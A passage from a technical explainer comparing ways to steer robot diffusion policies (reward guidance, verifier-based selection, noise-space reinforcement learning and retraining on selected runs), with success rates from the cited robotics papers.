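where R is the reward and λ is the guidance strength. If λ is zero, the policy runs as usual. If λ is very large, the plan follows the reward and largely ignores what the policy learned about moving an arm.

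Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off with human guidance in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*. In a simulated block-stacking task, a user sketched a path to the block the robot should handle next. Plans closer to the sketch received a higher reward. In the table below, "ranking" means best-of-K selection using the same measure of closeness.

| Method | Followed the user's wish | Movement succeeded | Both |
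|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Guidance in the first half of denoising | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Guidance throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |

Ranking the sampled plans never disrupted the robot's movements, but it could not get the robot to the right block when none of the plans went there. Guiding every denoising step bent the arm's path to match the sketch, but the robot then usually failed to pick up or place the block. The early denoising steps determine where the arm goes, so guiding only those steps left the policy free to work out the details. The percentages are consistent with as few as six or seven trials per method, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

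Wang and colleagues also repeated the denoising several times at each noise level, which gives the policy more chances to pull the plan back to a movement it has learned. If the user clicks on a point between two bowls, ordinary guidance may send the gripper into the gap, while guidance with repeated denoising tends to settle on the nearer bowl. In a real toy kitchen, the repeated version successfully did what the user wanted in 55% of interactions, compared with 34% for the unsteered policy. When users pushed the arm by hand instead, the policy switched to the behaviour they wanted 89% of the time but completed it only 30% of the time.

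In *VLS*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) replaced the person with a VLM. The VLM names the relevant objects, and other vision models mark 3D key points on them. The VLM then divides the task into stages. For each stage, it writes a short program that calculates a reward from the plan and the key points, such as how close the gripper comes to a plate. The program uses only differentiable operations, so the system can guide the policy without querying the VLM at every denoising step.

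VLS also adjusts the guidance strength as a stage progresses:

λ = λ_max · σ(1 − R_now/R_first)

R_first is the reward of the first action chunk in the stage, R_now is the reward of the latest chunk, and σ is the same S-shaped function that RoboMonkey's training uses. If rewards are positive, guidance starts at half its maximum and falls to 12% of the maximum once the reward has tripled, which gives the policy more control over the delicate final movements.

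On LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects or changes the instructions of familiar simulated tasks, VLS raised the success rate of a π0.5 policy from 23.7% to 36.8%. On CALVIN, another simulator, it succeeded 94% of the time with movable blocks and 87% with drawers, doors, buttons and switches. The unsteered policy succeeded about 13% and 9% of the time, respectively. VLS also beat Wang and colleagues' system and *DynaGuide* (2025), which guides plans with a learned model of their outcomes.

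One variant of VLS comes close to best-of-K selection, which was not among these baselines. The variant kept the steps that spread the candidates apart and copied the high-scoring ones during denoising, but did not use gradients. Its success rate dropped almost to zero, which suggests that choosing among the policy's own plans would have achieved little on these tasks. The full system is slow because it processes a batch of candidates and may update each one several times per denoising step.

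### Selection and guidance with the same verifier

*Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* compares selection and guidance more directly, using the same verifiers, trained on the policy's own runs, for both. Its guidance estimates the finished movement from the half-denoised plan, shifts that estimate in the direction that raises the verifier's score, and then continues denoising. The estimate is needed because the verifier was trained only on finished movements. *ReGuide* (2026) found that gradients worked better on the estimated movement than on the noisy plan. They raised success on a simulated handover task from 46.6% to 51.4%.

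The table shows success rates from the UF-OPS paper. The LIBERO rows use the time-to-success estimator, and the other rows show each method's result with the better of the two verifiers.

| Task | Unsteered | Best of ten | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | 25.5% | 56.3% | 75.3% |
| Hammer handover, known object positions | 56.6% | 62.7% | 66.9% |
| Square piece on peg, known object positions | 78.2% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
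| Hammer handover, camera images | 58.1% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| Square piece on peg, camera images | 70.1% | 83.5% | 77.6% |

Guidance did much better than selection on LIBERO, where the unsteered policy was weak. When the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, π0.5 succeeded 9.9% of the time without steering, 25% with selection and 78% with guidance. Selection probably did worse than guidance because its ten samples seldom included a good movement. When the robot had to put a wine bottle in a drawer, both methods reached only about 20%.

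Selection did better than guidance on both tasks with camera images, even though the researchers reported guidance at its best strength for each task. This may be because a verifier can rank two real samples correctly and still have a misleading gradient between them. The best guidance strength also varied widely. For the time-to-success estimator, it was 0.1 with known object positions, but 0.5 and 0.8 on the two camera tasks.

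Guidance used less of the policy's computing time because it generated one chunk per decision instead of ten. But the researchers chose selection for their real robot because it was simpler, and they warn that too much guidance can produce extreme actions. The same risk appeared in simulation, where the mismatched verifiers described earlier did far more harm with guidance than with selection.

### Learning which noise to use

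If a policy adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise determines its movement for a given observation. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this to steer the policy. Their method, DSRL, trains a small network by reinforcement learning to choose the noise, and treats the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment:

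1. The network receives the observation and outputs a noise vector w.
2. The frozen policy turns w into a movement.
3. The robot executes the movement and receives a reward.
4. Training makes the network more likely to choose noise that led to high rewards.

DSRL needs to set the policy's starting noise, which an online interface might not allow, but it doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients through its denoising steps. Several noise vectors can lead to the same movement, so DSRL can also learn from a single attempt about noise it has not tried. In some real-robot tests, it raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts.

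Unlike a fixed verifier, DSRL keeps learning from the steered robot. If it overrates a grasp, the robot tries that grasp and fails, and DSRL lowers its estimate. This doesn't help if the reward is wrong, for example if a cup with a gripper in the water counts as a success. DSRL's network would also need new training to respond to a warning about an oily handle.

The UF-OPS paper compared its verifiers with DSRL and found that which did better depended on the amount and kind of data. DSRL started with a success rate similar to that of the UF-OPS policy on the hammer handover, but after about 6,000 runs its rate fell to 24.8%. It needed roughly ten times as much data to improve on where it started. But on the LIBERO tasks, a version of DSRL matched and then beat UF-OPS with fewer attempts. UF-OPS learned only from runs of the unsteered policy, while DSRL could test each improvement.

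DSRL can also choose noise that the policy almost never saw in training. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, observed this on a simulated running robot, where DSRL's noise vectors grew longer as performance fell. In another test with four equally good goals, it abandoned some of them. Their own method, LP-DS, draws random noise ε as usual and adds a learned shift Δ:

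w = ε + Δ(o, ε), with the average of ‖Δ‖² at most δ

During training, a penalty on large shifts increases when the average exceeds δ and decreases when the average is below it. In most experiments δ was 0.35. For comparison, the random noise for eight actions of seven numbers each has an average squared length of 56. Simsir and Oguz report returns up to 25% higher than those of earlier methods, and more varied actions than DSRL's.

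Keeping the noise familiar also limits the movements the method can produce. If long training has made a policy produce nearly the same movement whatever the noise, choosing the noise helps as little as choosing among samples. Large policies are also difficult because the noise for a whole chunk contains many numbers. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to the large noise spaces of VLAs, and that in practice DSRL repeats a smaller noise vector across the chunk. The paper's alternative is to search for one noise vector that works well for every observation, which requires no extra network.

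Noise-space steering can be combined with selection. *OGPO* (2026), which retrains whole policies by reinforcement learning, compares its method with a version of DSRL that samples several actions from the steered policy and filters them with learned value functions.

### Retraining the policy

Retraining can teach a policy a skill that none of its sampled plans contain, and the retrained policy runs as fast as before. However, it requires access to the weights and enough computing power to update them. Nakamoto and colleagues report that retraining OpenVLA requires eight A100 data-centre graphics cards. Retraining with reinforcement learning is even harder for diffusion policies because the usual methods send gradients back through every denoising step, which Wagenmaker and colleagues describe as computationally intensive and numerically unstable.

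Nakamoto and colleagues compared V-GPS with fine-tuning on four simulated WidowX tasks. Octo-small succeeded 30% of the time on its own, 22% after fine-tuning on recordings from the same type of robot, and 38% with V-GPS. But Octo's original training had already included those recordings, so the fine-tuning added no new information. The result shows that more training on old data can lower the success rate, but not that selection beats fine-tuning on new demonstrations of the task.

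Nakamoto and colleagues also tested the policies that the reinforcement-learning algorithms had trained alongside V-GPS's value functions. These policies never succeeded on either of two tasks because they kept the gripper open. The researchers attribute this to the policies' simple Gaussian form, which is poorly suited to a gripper command that is either 0 or 1. The same value functions were useful for ranking Octo's actions, so a value function can be good enough for selection even when the policy trained with it fails.

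The CoVer experiments described earlier, in which a verifier helped more than additional training on the same data, are a fairer test.

### Retraining on selected runs

If a policy learns to imitate the plans the verifier picks, the robot no longer has to sample K plans for every decision. VERITAS, the system in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, fine-tunes the policy on the steered runs that succeed.

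In simulation, fine-tuning the policy on 656 successful steered runs raised its average success rate over four tasks by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for steering the original policy. Fine-tuning thus kept about three-quarters of the gain from steering. Most of the improvement came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The average gain on the other three tasks was 3.6 points. The comparison includes no policy fine-tuned on successful runs collected without steering, so it is unclear how much the verifier contributed beyond the removal of failures.

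On real robots, the researchers fine-tuned policies on 20 to 100 of their own runs and compared the results with fine-tuning on the same number of human demonstrations. In picking up a computer mouse, a policy fine-tuned on 50 of its own runs succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations, a difference of one success in 20 attempts. The two sources of data gave similar results overall, but tests this small could easily miss a sizeable difference.

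Discarding failed runs removes many of the verifier's mistakes, because a bad choice often makes the run fail. Mistakes that still let the robot finish the task remain in the training data. Suppose a policy grasps a cup by the handle half the time and by the rim half the time, and the verifier wrongly scores the rim grasp higher. With five candidates, the robot will choose the rim 97% of the time. If the success check tests only whether the cup reached the guest, nearly all the saved runs will show the wrong grasp.

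A policy retrained to copy those proportions would use the handle only 3% of the time. Replacing the verifier would then help little, because a batch of five plans would include a handle grasp 15% of the time, compared with 97% before retraining. With selection alone, replacing the verifier would fix the problem immediately, because the policy would not have changed.

The VERITAS paper raises a related concern that RoboMonkey's verifier may reinforce the policy's existing biases because it learned from actions like the policy's own. Retraining the policy on the verifier's choices could strengthen those biases with each round. Keeping a copy of the original policy makes it possible to undo the retraining, and mixing the original demonstrations into the new training data should preserve some variety. The success check also needs to be independent of the verifier. A simulator can check success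 from the objects' positions, but on a real robot a person may have to judge each run, as in the UF-OPS experiments.
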